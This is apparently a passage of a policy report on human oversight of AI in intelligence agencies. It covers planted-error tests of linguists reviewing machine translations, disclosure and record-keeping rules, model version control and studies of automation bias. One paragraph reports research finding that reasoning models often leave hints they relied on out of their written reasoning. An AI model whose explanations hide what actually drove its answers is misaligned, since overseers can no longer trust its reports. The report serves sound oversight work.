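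Courts have had to solve the same problem when companies in a lawsuit use software to decide which documents their lawyers will read. An order of the United States District Court, N.D. Illinois, in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), set out a test that combines sampling with blind re-review. A company that used such software had to draw 3,000 documents at random:

- 500 that its review had marked as relevant
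- 500 that a person had marked as irrelevant
- 2,000 that the software had excluded before anyone read them

The company mixed them together without labels, and a lawyer who knew the case judged each one without knowing which pile it came from. The results went into a formula for recall, the share of all relevant documents that the review found:

Recall = found / (found + wrongly rejected by people + never reviewed)

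The company estimated each number by multiplying the size of the pile by the share of its sample that the expert judged relevant. The formula separates reviewers' mistakes from the software's exclusions, so an inspector could use it to see whether an agency needed better reviewers or a lower cut-off.

Under the order, recall of around 70% to 80% was consistent with an adequate review, but not decisive. Whether the missed documents contained anything new or important also counted. This matters even more in intelligence, where 98 of the 99 lost messages might repeat what analysts already knew and the other might be the only one to mention missile parts.

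### Settling what the right answer was

Each of these tests needs someone to decide which outputs were wrong. Later events don't reliably show this, since the ship may sail on Thursday despite the mistranslation. The inspector should compare an output with its source, because the recording can be used to establish what the agent said even if nobody learns whether the ship sailed.

Experts also make mistakes, which can distort the count of model errors when those errors are rare. Suppose the model gets 50 of 1,000 translations wrong, and an excellent linguist who re-reviews them all is wrong 3% of the time. She will wrongly contradict about 28 of the 950 good translations. If the inspector counted every disagreement as a model error, more than a third of the errors counted would be the linguist's own. A third person should therefore listen to the disputed passages without knowing the source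 of each translation. If the experts still can't agree, the inspector should report the passage as unclear and not hold it against the reviewer.

Planted errors mostly avoid this difficulty because the tester knows the right answer in advance. Houston's quality staff buy blood samples with a known alcohol concentration, and have supervisors analyse seized drugs before the drugs are used as tests.

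A finished assessment may have no right answer to test reviewers against. Nobody can say for certain whether "the supplier will probably resume shipments in spring" was a good judgement, even after spring arrives. The inspector can still test whether reviewers check that a draft follows from its evidence. She could plant a draft that cites a report for something it doesn't contain, or one that changes "possibly" to "probably". Houston judges some fingerprint cases in a similar way. A planted print may never become visible, so the analyst passes if she used the correct sequence of techniques to look for it.

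### A test an oversight body could run

Several Five Eyes oversight bodies already have the access to systems and staff that such a test requires, though none has published one. Airport security offers a precedent for an outside tester. In 2017 the inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security ran covert tests at airports and found deficiencies in how screeners performed, according to a later GAO report. GAO's own auditors watched 26 of the TSA's tests for that report. Testing reviewers on real work would also fill a gap in the research. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most work on human oversight is either conceptual or uses controlled studies of mostly artificial tasks.

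The inspector would start with one tool in one unit, say a group of linguists who approve 500 machine translations a day. Before the test, the agency would state in writing what share of errors it relies on the linguists to catch. Otherwise, it could declare itself satisfied with any result. The ICO similarly expects organisations to document target accuracy rates and acceptable tolerances.

Next, two cleared linguists from outside the unit would do a blind re-review of all the translations rejected in one month and a few hundred approved ones. This would give a rough error rate for the model and a set of its real mistakes. The inspector would base her planted errors on those mistakes, using recordings with invented speakers, and would include omissions as well as changed words. She would also add some correct translations in the same style so that a unit couldn't score well by rejecting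 anything odd.

She would then plant one error a day for 60 working days. The model already produces about 25 wrong translations a day, so one more would hardly change how alert the linguists are. Planting 50 a day would be quicker, but it would measure how people behave when errors are unusually common.

Linguists in another unit would also translate the same 60 recordings, but without seeing the model's version. Suppose they get the crucial passage right in 54 cases, while the reviewers catch 42 of the 60 errors and miss 18. The six passages that the other unit got wrong were probably just difficult. The reviewers probably missed the other 12 errors because they read the model's translation first, although a difference in skill or workload between the units could explain some of them. Without this comparison, the agency could attribute every miss to poor call quality.

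The agency's head, a lawyer and one or two technical staff would have to know about the test, but the unit's managers would not be told. Everyone in the unit would know that tests happen, but not when. The inspector would keep the list of planted items and receive the results directly from the system, so that nobody in the agency could hide the bad ones.

Her classified report would go to the agency's head and to the minister or committee responsible. It would give the number of errors planted and caught, the confidence interval, the number of good translations rejected and the unit's workload at the time. A public version could give the catch rate without naming the language or the tool. She would repeat the test with the same mix of errors when the agency changed the model, because catching 70% of subtle errors might be better work than catching 90% of obvious ones.

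If the agency could not allow this in live work, the inspector could run an announced exercise on a copy of last month's queue. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* warns that planted tests plausibly overstate detection because people behave differently when they suspect a test, and in an announced exercise the reviewers would know they were being tested. The result would still be useful as a rough upper limit, since a unit that catches only half the errors when it knows it is being watched is unlikely to do better in its ordinary work.

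### Objections to planting errors

The most serious objection is that a false item could end up in real intelligence. An analyst might find the planted translation in a search and put it in a report before anyone withdrew it, or the agency might use it to train the next model. To prevent a similar problem, Houston registers its false fingerprints only in a local database. It uses them only in cases of property and other nonviolent crime, because its procedures would send prints from more serious cases to state or federal systems. It also keeps planted DNA out of the national database by checking against a list of staff and purchased DNA profiles.

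An intelligence agency could hide each planted item from everyone except the assigned reviewer, block it from other software and delete it once the reviewer had decided. The inspector and a technical officer could each check every evening that no planted items remained. Using invented speakers would keep real people from acquiring false records, provided someone first checked that the names and numbers belonged to nobody. Software can still fail, and an agency could reasonably refuse to accept any risk in threat warnings or military targeting. Units doing that work should get the exercise instead.

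Staff may also learn to recognise the tests. An invented shipping agent has no earlier calls on file, and a linguist might notice. Suppose reviewers catch 42 of the 60 planted errors, or 70%. If they caught four of those because they recognised them as tests, their rate on the rest is 38 of 56, or 68%. If they recognised 20, it falls to 22 of 40, or 55%. The inspector could give reviewers a way to mark an item as a suspected test, and report the catch rate with and without those items. It does no harm if linguists listen more carefully because any recording might be a test, but Riz à Porta and colleagues worry that airport screeners may look for the flaws of a planted image instead of looking for weapons, and linguists could pick up the same habit.

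If the catch rate becomes a target, managers could meet it by making the errors easier, hinting at the test dates or encouraging staff to reject more translations. Having outsiders control the test guards against the first two, and counting wrongly rejected translations guards against the third. Insiders can also be stricter than outsiders. When the TSA's own staff took over screeners' annual certification tests from a contractor, pass rates fell because the new examiners scored less flexibly. An inspector should write down what counts as a catch before the test begins, for example whether a linguist who queries "will" without correcting it has caught the error.

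Testing also takes employees' time and can make them anxious. Reviewing 60 recordings at five minutes each takes only five hours, spread across the unit over 12 weeks. The anxiety may be the greater burden. TSA screeners complained that parts of their annual test made them nervous enough to perform worse, and the agency responded by splitting it into quarterly parts and allowing practice runs. It would be fair for an intelligence agency to report results only for the unit, delete individual scores and forbid managers to use them for discipline. This would rule out the individual retraining that TIP provides, but six errors per person are too few to show who needs it.

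Planting errors is also less intrusive than logging every click, and the results could help the staff. If a unit's linguists caught 85% of planted errors when they had 60 recordings a day and 55% when they had 200, they would have good evidence for a smaller workload.

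## What must be recorded and disclosed, and to whom

To find out how a particular mistranslation reached a minister in March, an inspector needs records that the agency made at the time. A test with planted errors can measure how well a unit checks translations over 12 weeks, but it can't show how that one error got through. Other people need different information about AI.

| Who | What they need | In the shipping example |
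|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | The source, the model's known errors, the uncertainty in this passage and a sign that a model wrote it | A link to the sentence in the recording, and a warning that the model often writes "will" for "should" |
| Reader of the finished report | How far AI shaped it, and whether anyone checked | "Machine translation, not checked against the recording" |
| Oversight body | An inventory of systems, version histories, test results, and logs linking output, reviewer and decision | The whole trail from the recording to the sentence in the report |
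| Public | Enough to judge the safeguards | The share of translations that linguists check and of errors that they catch |

An agency can give one of these groups the information it needs and still fail the others. A linguist with two hundred recordings to finish by noon won't read a sixty-page test report, and a minister can't use a version number.

### What to show the reviewer

The linguist first needs to know that a model wrote the English translation. If she thinks a colleague wrote it, she will look for the mistakes that colleagues make. She also needs a warning specific enough to act on. If the same banner about AI mistakes appears above all two hundred translations, she has no reason to replay one recording rather than another.

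The agency should tell the linguist who checks translations how many errors the software's flags miss. Suppose the software flags 100 of 1,000 translations as doubtful, and these include 30 of the 50 errors. If she has time to replay only 100 recordings, following the flags will lead her to 30 errors, compared with about five if she chose at random. But 20 errors remain among the 900 unflagged translations, and she may start to treat those translations as cleared.

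Flags like these often depend on the model's own confidence scores, which help only if they are calibrated. If they are, about 90% of the passages scored at 90%, for example, are right. Scores calibrated on clear broadcast speech may be far too high on a crackling phone line, so the agency has to test them on the kind of material the linguist handles.

Intelligence Community Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which sets common rules for American intelligence agencies, requires that staff be able to review, challenge and reject AI-derived findings "when appropriate". It doesn't list what the software must show staff for them to do this.

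### Whether explanations help

Having the model explain its answers, a popular remedy, can make people rely more on those answers, including the wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports this result from its main experiment, in which 308 people answered factual questions with help from a language model. The model's answers were sometimes wrong and came with or without an explanation and sources. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

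Si and colleagues (2024) found something similar in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, in which 80 people checked factual claims. Reading a model's explanation was faster than using a search engine and about as accurate overall, but people tended to believe the explanation when it was wrong. When the model argued both for and against the claim, people were less likely to rely on it too much, but they still did no better than with the search engine.

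Explanations worked better in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023). Across five studies, 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They accepted fewer wrong answers when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, because people could easily solve those themselves.

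The difference fits Fok and Weld's argument that an explanation helps only if people can use it to check the answer, as they could with the mazes and the sources. An explanation that only adds prose from the same model makes the answer more persuasive without making it easier to check. A model that has turned "should" into "will" can also write a sensible paragraph about why a shipping agent would be so definite. None of these experiments tested linguists or intelligence analysts, who might be harder to persuade.

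The explanation may also misdescribe what the model did. A model generates its explanation the same way it generates the translation, and nothing guarantees that the explanation describes the computation behind the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to test questions and looked at cases where the model had evidently used the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better or worse. An agency should still log any explanation, because it is part of what the reviewer saw, but an inspector shouldn't accept it as evidence of why the model wrote "will".

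### What American standards require for the reader

The United States has unusually detailed public rules about what an intelligence report must disclose about its basis. According to the Belfer Center (2024), these rules grew out of a 2004 reform law that drew on the inquiries into the September 11 attacks and into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Intelligence Community Directive 203, requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must also explain how uncertain their main judgements are, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and conclusions. Each agency must regularly review its products against these standards.

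Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires reports to have numbered endnotes that give each source's originator, date and identifier. Reports must also describe anything that affects a source's quality, such as its age or possible bias.

Neither directive mentions AI, but both apply to AI-written text because they set standards for the product, whoever or whatever drafted it. An analyst who pastes a model's paragraph into an assessment has to source it and explain its uncertainty as if she had written it herself. Directive 505 also requires agencies to design and deploy their AI, where relevant, so that staff can follow the other two directives.

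A reader would still learn little about the shipping message from the endnotes. An endnote should cite the most original source "in a form appropriate for use in analysis". For an analyst who doesn't speak the language, that is presumably the English translation, not the recording. The description of an intelligence source has to come from the source document, so if the translation doesn't mention a model, the endnote probably won't either. The required fields don't include the translator or whoever checked the translation.

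The sourcing rules are also limited to the types of analytic product that agencies put on a central list. If the CIA's first AI-generated report was a write-up of raw information from human sources, as one account of the speech implies, it may not have needed endnotes.

The nearest thing to an AI citation rule came in December 2024, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence issued a standard, ICS 206-01, on citing public and commercial data. Federal News Network reported that it covers AI-generated material, including the output of generative models, and applies to all-source analysis as well as reports based only on open sources. A checklist that Zubic drew up in *ICS 206–01* lists the details that analysts should record about an AI tool:

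- its name and version
- measures of its performance
- where its training data came from
- relevant settings

Pangea Research, which publishes guides for open-source researchers, describes the standard as treating AI tools like human sources. A model's training data corresponds to an informant's access, and its accuracy rate to the informant's reliability. The comparison is useful but fits a translation model badly, because the shipping agent is the source of the message and the model is more like the interpreter. A reader needs to know about both, but might mistake two citations for two separate sources.

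An example citation from the standard that Mason quotes in *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT* names a fictional chatbot and gives the prompt, which requested a report on Beijing with citations from National Geographic. A reader could try the prompt again, but wouldn't learn whether anyone had checked that the National Geographic citations were real.

The standard covers public and commercial information, so it doesn't clearly apply to intercepts. An analyst must cite the tool when a chatbot summarises the history of Beijing, but has no equally explicit instruction to do so when relying on a machine translation of an intercepted phone call, where far more is at stake.

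### Labels on AI-generated intelligence

The presidential warning rule that lapsed in June 2026 applied only to reports based solely on AI. Directive 505 has a broader rule, which requires agencies to tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when the data they receive was "produced or substantially influenced" by the agencies' AI, unless operational, security or source-protection reasons prevent it.

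It is unclear whether this rule survived the White House memorandum of June 2026, though an inspector general could settle the question with a letter. Directive 505 was meant to advance the goals of President Biden's rescinded memorandum, which suggests that it no longer applies. However, it cites older laws and an older executive order as its legal authority, which suggests that it is still in force. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives*, an unofficial list, still included it in July 2026 and marked some other directives as withdrawn. This is weak evidence that the directive remains in force, because the list omits the later amendments to the analytic standards.

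Even if the rule is kept, the phrase "substantially influenced" is a problem. If it covers any report for which a model ranked or translated some of the material, nearly every report will soon carry the label, and readers will stop noticing it. If it covers only reports that a model mostly wrote, the shipping report will not be labeled, although its most important sentence depends on a mistranslation. A note beside that sentence would be more useful than a label on the whole report.

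Another gap is that Directive 505 exempts free, unmodified public AI tools from most of its requirements, including the label, as long as staff use them lawfully and on the same terms as the public. Whether the label is required could therefore depend on which chatbot an analyst used rather than how much the chatbot contributed.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, has gone further on disclosure than any other agency is publicly known to have. In June 2025 its director, Frank Whitworth, said the agency now put a standard template reading "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around products that no person had touched. According to Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'*, Whitworth wanted commanders, the defence secretary and the president to know this about what they were looking at, so that they could ask more questions.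 The template distinguishes between automated interpretation of an image and automated distribution of the product. Software fills in the template from information about the product, so no one has to remember to add it.

This label is more candid than most official statements about human review, because it discloses that no person reviewed the identification. A commander who sees that software identified the missile launcher can send the image to an analyst before sending an aircraft. But the published descriptions don't mention an error rate, so the commander may not know how far to trust the identification. A reader could also take the absence of a label to mean that a person carefully checked the image, when the person may only have clicked "approve".

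Whitworth's successor, Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that NGA would soon finish an AI framework covering governance, and that people would stay in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026) does not report what will happen to the label.

### Putting the model's errors into words

A reader who knows only that a model was involved can't tell how much less certain the conclusion is. Directive 203 gives analysts a fixed vocabulary for probability, in which "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" means 80–95%. A doubtful translation can lower a judgement from "very likely" to "likely".

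Suppose the analyst thinks there is a 90% chance of a Thursday departure if the agent said "will" and a 50% chance if he said "should". Tests show that when the model writes "will" on a poor phone line, it is right 70% of the time. The probability of a Thursday departure is then:

0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 50% = 78%

The report should therefore call the departure "likely". An analyst who assumes the translation is correct will write "very likely", and her reasoning will look sound. To correct for translation errors, she needs the model's accuracy on this kind of passage. With its overall accuracy of 95%, she would get 88% and still write "very likely".

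*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024), a study by CETaS at the Alan Turing Institute for GCHQ and Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, examined how to convey this sort of uncertainty to senior officials. It concluded that AI can add to the uncertainty already in intelligence analysis. It recommended presenting technical information in layers, so that the assessment itself makes sense to a reader with no technical background and details of the system's performance and limits are available to those who want them. It also recommended a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in analysis.

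Layered disclosure suits busy readers, but a minister will ask for the next layer only if she suspects a problem. The top layer should therefore include any weakness that could change the conclusion. In the shipping report, this might be a brief note that the timing depends on an unchecked machine translation.

Some American practice since then resembles parts of this advice. The open-source citation standard includes performance measures, and NGA's label quickly shows readers what a machine did. NGA has also described a pilot scheme for accrediting models that interpret imagery. Accreditation can produce the test results the analyst needs for her calculation, but they help only if someone passes them on to her.

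### One line in a report, traced back

Suppose an inspector wants to know why a report stated that "the supplier has confirmed a Thursday departure". The agent had said that the shipment *should* leave on Thursday, if the paperwork cleared. A record that let her reconstruct what happened might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Source | Recording number, date, warrant reference and storage location |
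| Translation model | Name, version, settings, instructions and time of use |
| Known limits | 95% accurate overall; on poor phone lines, 70% of its uses of "will" are right; last test in January |
| Original output | "The shipment will leave on Thursday, if the paperwork clears" |
| What the reviewer saw | English text and a link to the audio; no warning about poor lines |
| Review | Linguist 114, qualified in the language; opened the item at 11:42 and approved it at 11:43 without playing the audio; 160th item of the morning |
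| Reviewer's changes and reasons | None |
| Summary | Model and version; the forty-one translations it received; its full paragraph, which omits the paperwork |
| Report sentence | Each draft, showing whether the analyst or an AI assistant wrote it |
| Approval and label | Editor, manager, time, and any notice to readers about AI |
| Distribution | Recipients, and any later correction |

The record contains at least three changes. The translation model turned "should" into "will", and the summarising model dropped the condition. Then a person or a piece of software turned an agent's remark into the supplier's confirmation. An inspector who had only the endnote would blame the translation for all the changes. With the drafts, she can tell whether the analyst or an AI assistant made the last one.

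The record also helps determine who is responsible. Linguist 114 approved a wrong translation in a minute, but it was her 160th item, and the software didn't warn her about poor lines even though the agency knew of the weakness.

The agency has to keep the model's original output because it may not be able to reproduce it later. Many language models choose words partly at random, and the supplier may have retired the version that was used. The text takes up little space. At 3,000 translations a day and five kilobytes each, a year's output comes to about 5.5 gigabytes. Recordings are much larger, and privacy law may require the agency to delete them. If they are deleted, the inspector can still see what the linguist did but can't check whether she was right.

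The American sourcing rules require agencies to keep a record of sources that change or disappear, such as a web page or a chat session, for at least one year. For products with a stated period of validity, the limit is that period or five years, whichever is shorter. A model's output could plausibly count as such a source. An oversight body that reviews a tool every two years would need a longer minimum, and should ask for one before the agency starts using the tool.

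Directive 505 provides for some of the wider records that oversight bodies need:

- a central registry of the agencies' AI models
- an inventory of restricted uses, and of waivers from the minimum safeguards
- periodic audits by each agency of its own AI
- continuing or periodic tests for unexpected changes in performance

Agencies must also keep data traceable from the AI's input to its output, "to the maximum extent practicable".

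These records would give an inspector a good start, if they are still required. But a registry of models may not show which units use a model or for what, and a translation tool may not count as a restricted use. The directive requires that an agency's own staff be able to verify the audits, but that provision doesn't mention outside bodies. The directive also doesn't require a log linking an output to the person who approved it, which is the most important record for human review.

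### What the public can be told

The public can't inspect the shipping file, but it could judge a few numbers, such as how many AI tools an agency uses for translation, what share of the output people check against the source, and how many planted errors those checkers caught. It would be better if the oversight body, rather than the agency, published these, because the agency has an interest in favorable numbers.

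A simple test for publishing a fact is whether somebody could use it to avoid detection. If an agency announced that its model does badly on a particular dialect, smugglers who speak that dialect would have a reason to use it on the phone. Publishing the overall share of errors that reviewers catch across a large group of languages carries much less risk, particularly if the figure is a year old.

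NGA told Breaking Defense that it could not release an image or the full text of its label. A blank template might partly reveal which steps the agency automates, but Whitworth had already described two of them publicly. Outsiders who haven't seen the label can't judge whether a commander would understand it.

### Classification and suppliers' secrets

The complete record of the shipping message would be more sensitive than the report, because it combines the source, the method and the names of staff. The agency can reduce the risk by storing each part separately and linking the parts by number. An analyst would see that a linguist had checked the translation, and an inspector with the right clearance could follow the number to the recording. The sourcing rules already take a somewhat similar approach, letting analysts leave out parts of an endnote that would raise the report's classification,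 as long as someone with the right access can still find the source.

Classification is a weaker reason for hiding AI use from a reader who is cleared to see the report. She already knows that the agency intercepted the message, and learning that software translated it seldom reveals much more. Directive 505 nevertheless allows agencies to omit the notice for operational or security reasons. An oversight body could ask how often they do so, because several thousand omissions a year would suggest habit rather than a real need for secrecy.

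A supplier may refuse to reveal its training data or how its model works, and its contract with the agency may allow this. An inspector can do without most of this information. To find out whether a model turns "should" into "will", she needs recordings and permission to run them through the model, but not its source code. The contract should give the agency and its overseers the right to test the model, an exact version number for each output, notice of changes, and logs that the agency holds itself. These terms are much easier to get before signing than after an error.

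Training data matters in one case, when the supplier trained the model on the recordings that the agency uses to test it, because the test scores will then be too high. The agency can avoid this by testing with recordings that have never left its own systems.

### Tools from partner states

The New Zealand inspector-general has pointed out that an agency may understand little about a tool that a partner supplies. It may also know little about how a partner produced a translation. Under the American sourcing rules, an endnote can identify the originator of a foreign service's report only by country. If that country's agency used a model to translate the shipping message, the American analyst might assume that a linguist translated it.

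Intelligence services also commonly expect their partners to get permission before sharing their material, sometimes even with an oversight body. So the inspector who finds the bad translation may have no right to see how the partner made it, and the partner's own inspector, who does have that right, doesn't know about the error.

The partner's overseer could test the tool in its own country and share only the error rate and known weaknesses with its counterpart, not the recordings. The Five Eyes oversight bodies already exchange methods, but sharing results about a named tool would probably need the agencies' consent. In the meantime, the receiving agency could ask its partners to mark machine translations, and treat any unmarked translation as unchecked.

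### Models that change after testing

A test result applies to the system as the agency tested it. If the supplier later updates the model, or an engineer changes its instructions, the system may translate "should" differently. New software for cleaning up the audio could have the same effect without changing the model's version number. A useful version history therefore records changes to everything that can affect the output.

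The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that national security staff depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This gives agencies leverage over suppliers, but the memorandum doesn't define "materially" or require a new test after an approved change. It also directs agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available "without delay" and to buy from several suppliers, so there will be many changes to approve.

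Directive 505 requires at least 30 days' notice of an expected change only if the change could seriously disrupt another agency's work or degrade a function assigned to the agencies. An update that made one unit's translations slightly worse would probably not require notice.

The agency could keep a fixed set of 200 recordings with translations that linguists have agreed on, and test the model on it after every change. If the old version made 10 errors and the new one makes 20, the agency should find out why before relying on it. The set is too small to reveal a slight decline, but it could include extra examples of known weaknesses, such as "should" on a poor line. The inspector would then have a dated result for each version, and could see whether the agency had tested the one Linguist 114 was using.

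## Training and working methods that help reviewers catch faulty assumptions

A reviewer can check every sentence of a draft against its cited source and still approve a false conclusion, because the source may be an earlier report that omitted a doubt. American agencies made this mistake on a large scale before the invasion of Iraq, two decades before they had language models to write summaries.

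### How a doubt disappears

In October 2002 the US intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate stating that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. Inspectors later found neither the stockpiles nor the revived programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that these judgements "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting" (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Part of the problem was what the committee called layering, in which analysts based some assessments on earlier judgements "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments" (committee conclusions, reproduced on OnTheIssues). Their managers had not encouraged them to challenge their assumptions.

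The judgement that Iraq was making chemical weapons again is a good example. The WMD Commission, a presidential inquiry that reported in 2005, traced much of it to satellite images of what looked like a kind of tanker truck that Iraq had once used with chemical munitions. Analysts inferred that Iraq was moving such munitions, and therefore that it was making them again. Each inference was plausible if the previous one was right. But the trucks also had innocent uses, and activity may have seemed to rise because the sites were being photographed more often.

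A model can start the same process earlier, before any analyst has read the raw report. Suppose a source tells an agency that his cousin at the factory says the shipping agent's machine parts are for rockets, though the cousin has never seen the drawings. A model summarising forty reports writes that "a source with family access says the parts are for rockets". In March an analyst writes in a report that the factory makes rocket parts. In June a colleague gives a model that report and figures showing that shipments have doubled, and the model drafts the sentence "The buyer is likely expanding its rocket programme."

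Say there is a 50% chance that the cousin is right. If he is, there is an 80% chance that the buyer will use the parts itself instead of reselling them, and if both are true, a 75% chance that doubled shipments mean a bigger programme. Leaving aside any other evidence, the probability of the whole chain is:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 = 30%

American agencies call a 30% probability "unlikely". The June analyst takes the first two steps as established, gets 75% and approves "likely". She has checked that the draft matches the March report. Someone has to go back to the source's own words to catch the error, so a useful test of any training course or working method is whether it gets people to do that.

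### Warnings and first-hand failures

The easiest remedy is to tell reviewers about automation bias. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) compared a warning alone with a warning plus experience of the aid failing. It analysed results from 23 engineering students who ran a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. All were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training.

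In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only been warned, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid fail during training. When it missed another fault later, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the others failed to notice in time, so the warned group had learned nearly as much from one failure during the test as the others had from their training.

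When the aid then gave a wrong diagnosis, 74% of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched more closely when it was silent, but trusted its diagnoses as much as before. An earlier experiment by the same researchers found the reverse: students who had met wrong diagnoses in training checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch more closely when there was no alarm. With about a dozen people in each group, the exact percentages are unreliable, but the pattern suggests that practice with mistranslated verbs won't teach analysts to notice when the AI leaves out an expression of doubt, and that they need to experience such omissions in training too.

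(Even looking is not always enough. About a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had called up every reading they needed to see that it was wrong.)

In a 2000 experiment on simulated flying, *Automation Bias and Errors*, Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that training people about automation bias reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed from an automated aid, but not the number of problems they missed when the aid gave no alert. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, states that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, which is a little too strong if it means that they have no effect.

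These experiments used alarms and cockpit gauges. Newer ones with language models, or with advice labelled as AI, have had mixed results. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave 36 Estonian school-leavers eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong. Students who had first spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works and fails accepted 49% of the wrong answers, against 56% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also rejected 37% of the right answers, against 19%. The reading had made them more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Overall, they misjudged 43% of the answers, against 38% for the others.

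Longer, more practical teaching did better in Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*. French pupils aged 13 to 15 spent a two-hour workshop predicting whether a prompt would work, judging the reply and deciding what to ask next. Two days later they solved science problems with a chatbot, using suggested prompts that were sometimes too vague. After using a vague prompt, pupils who had attended the workshop asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% for pupils who had not. But the groups may have differed in other ways, because the researchers assigned whole classes instead of individuals and 27 pupils who attended the workshop missed the test.

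In a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, doctors with 20 hours of AI training were still misled by faulty AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors whose course had covered the critical evaluation of AI output. Those who could consult correct advice from ChatGPT had an average diagnostic score of 85%, compared with 73% for those whose advice was wrong in half the cases. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no untrained doctors, who might have done even worse, so it can't show whether the course helped.

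Simple warnings have the most contradictory record. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) asked people to classify invented tissue samples with help from an AI that was always wrong about one type. People who were told that 20% of its advice was wrong made fewer errors on that type than people who were told nothing, at least in the later part of the task. The uninformed group later estimated the AI's error rate at 22%, close to the true 17%, so they had noticed its mistakes and followed it anyway. In a third experiment, people with AI advice made more errors than people working alone, and the warning only partly prevented this.

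By contrast, Peters and Scharlau found that urging people to distrust an AI tended to make their performance worse, according to TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?* *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a trial in which a warning lowered people's general trust in AI but left them just as influenced by its specific false claims. One reason for the disagreement may be that some warnings are easier to act on than others. An analyst warned that "this model drops doubts from human-source reports" knows what to look for and where, but if she is told only that "AI can make mistakes", she has no idea which of her forty reports to open.

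### Judging before seeing the answer

Another approach is to change the order of work so that reviewers have to think before they accept an AI's suggestion. Psychologists call such methods cognitive forcing functions. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on people who had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographs of meals. Some participants chose an ingredient before they saw the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. A comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

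| | Suggestion shown at once | Forced pause | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | 64% | 48% | – |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Right over all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The pauses reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. On the questions the AI got wrong, people who had to pause still did far worse than people without AI. Across all the questions, the pauses made no significant difference. The AI was wrong on only a quarter of them, so the figures imply that people who had to pause lost most of their gain by doing slightly worse when the AI was right. An agency that cares about average accuracy would see little reason to introduce pauses, but one that employs reviewers specifically to catch errors might find the trade-off worthwhile.

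People also rated the system as slightly more complex with the pauses, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Asking staff which design they prefer is a poor way to choose one, because the participants who most wanted to keep using the system did worst when it was wrong.

Making a judgment before seeing the software's answer takes more time in translation than in a photograph quiz. A linguist would seldom have time to hear every recording in full before seeing the English, but she could do it for single sentences. Before showing her the translation of a passage that a report relied on, the software could play ten seconds of audio and prompt her to type the verb. Forty such checks at a minute each would take 40 minutes, and she would have heard "should" before seeing "will" in the translation. If the software gave her the cousin's report, the analyst in June could similarly write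 down what he actually knew before she opened the draft.

*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes 77 people who worked with a language model that gave them planted misinformation. Those who accepted little of it tended to read the task carefully at the start and to work independently after checking the model's reply. Those who accepted more kept going back to the reply and copied whole paragraphs. Careful people may both work this way and resist errors, so teaching these habits might not help reviewers catch errors, but an agency could try it at little expense.

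### Accountability, second readers and breaks

The benefit of holding reviewers accountable depends on what they have to answer for. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that students made fewer automation errors if they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Having to justify other parts of the job, such as their response time, did not reduce errors. A unit that counts translations per day is holding its linguists accountable for speed, even if its stated policy is to put accuracy first.

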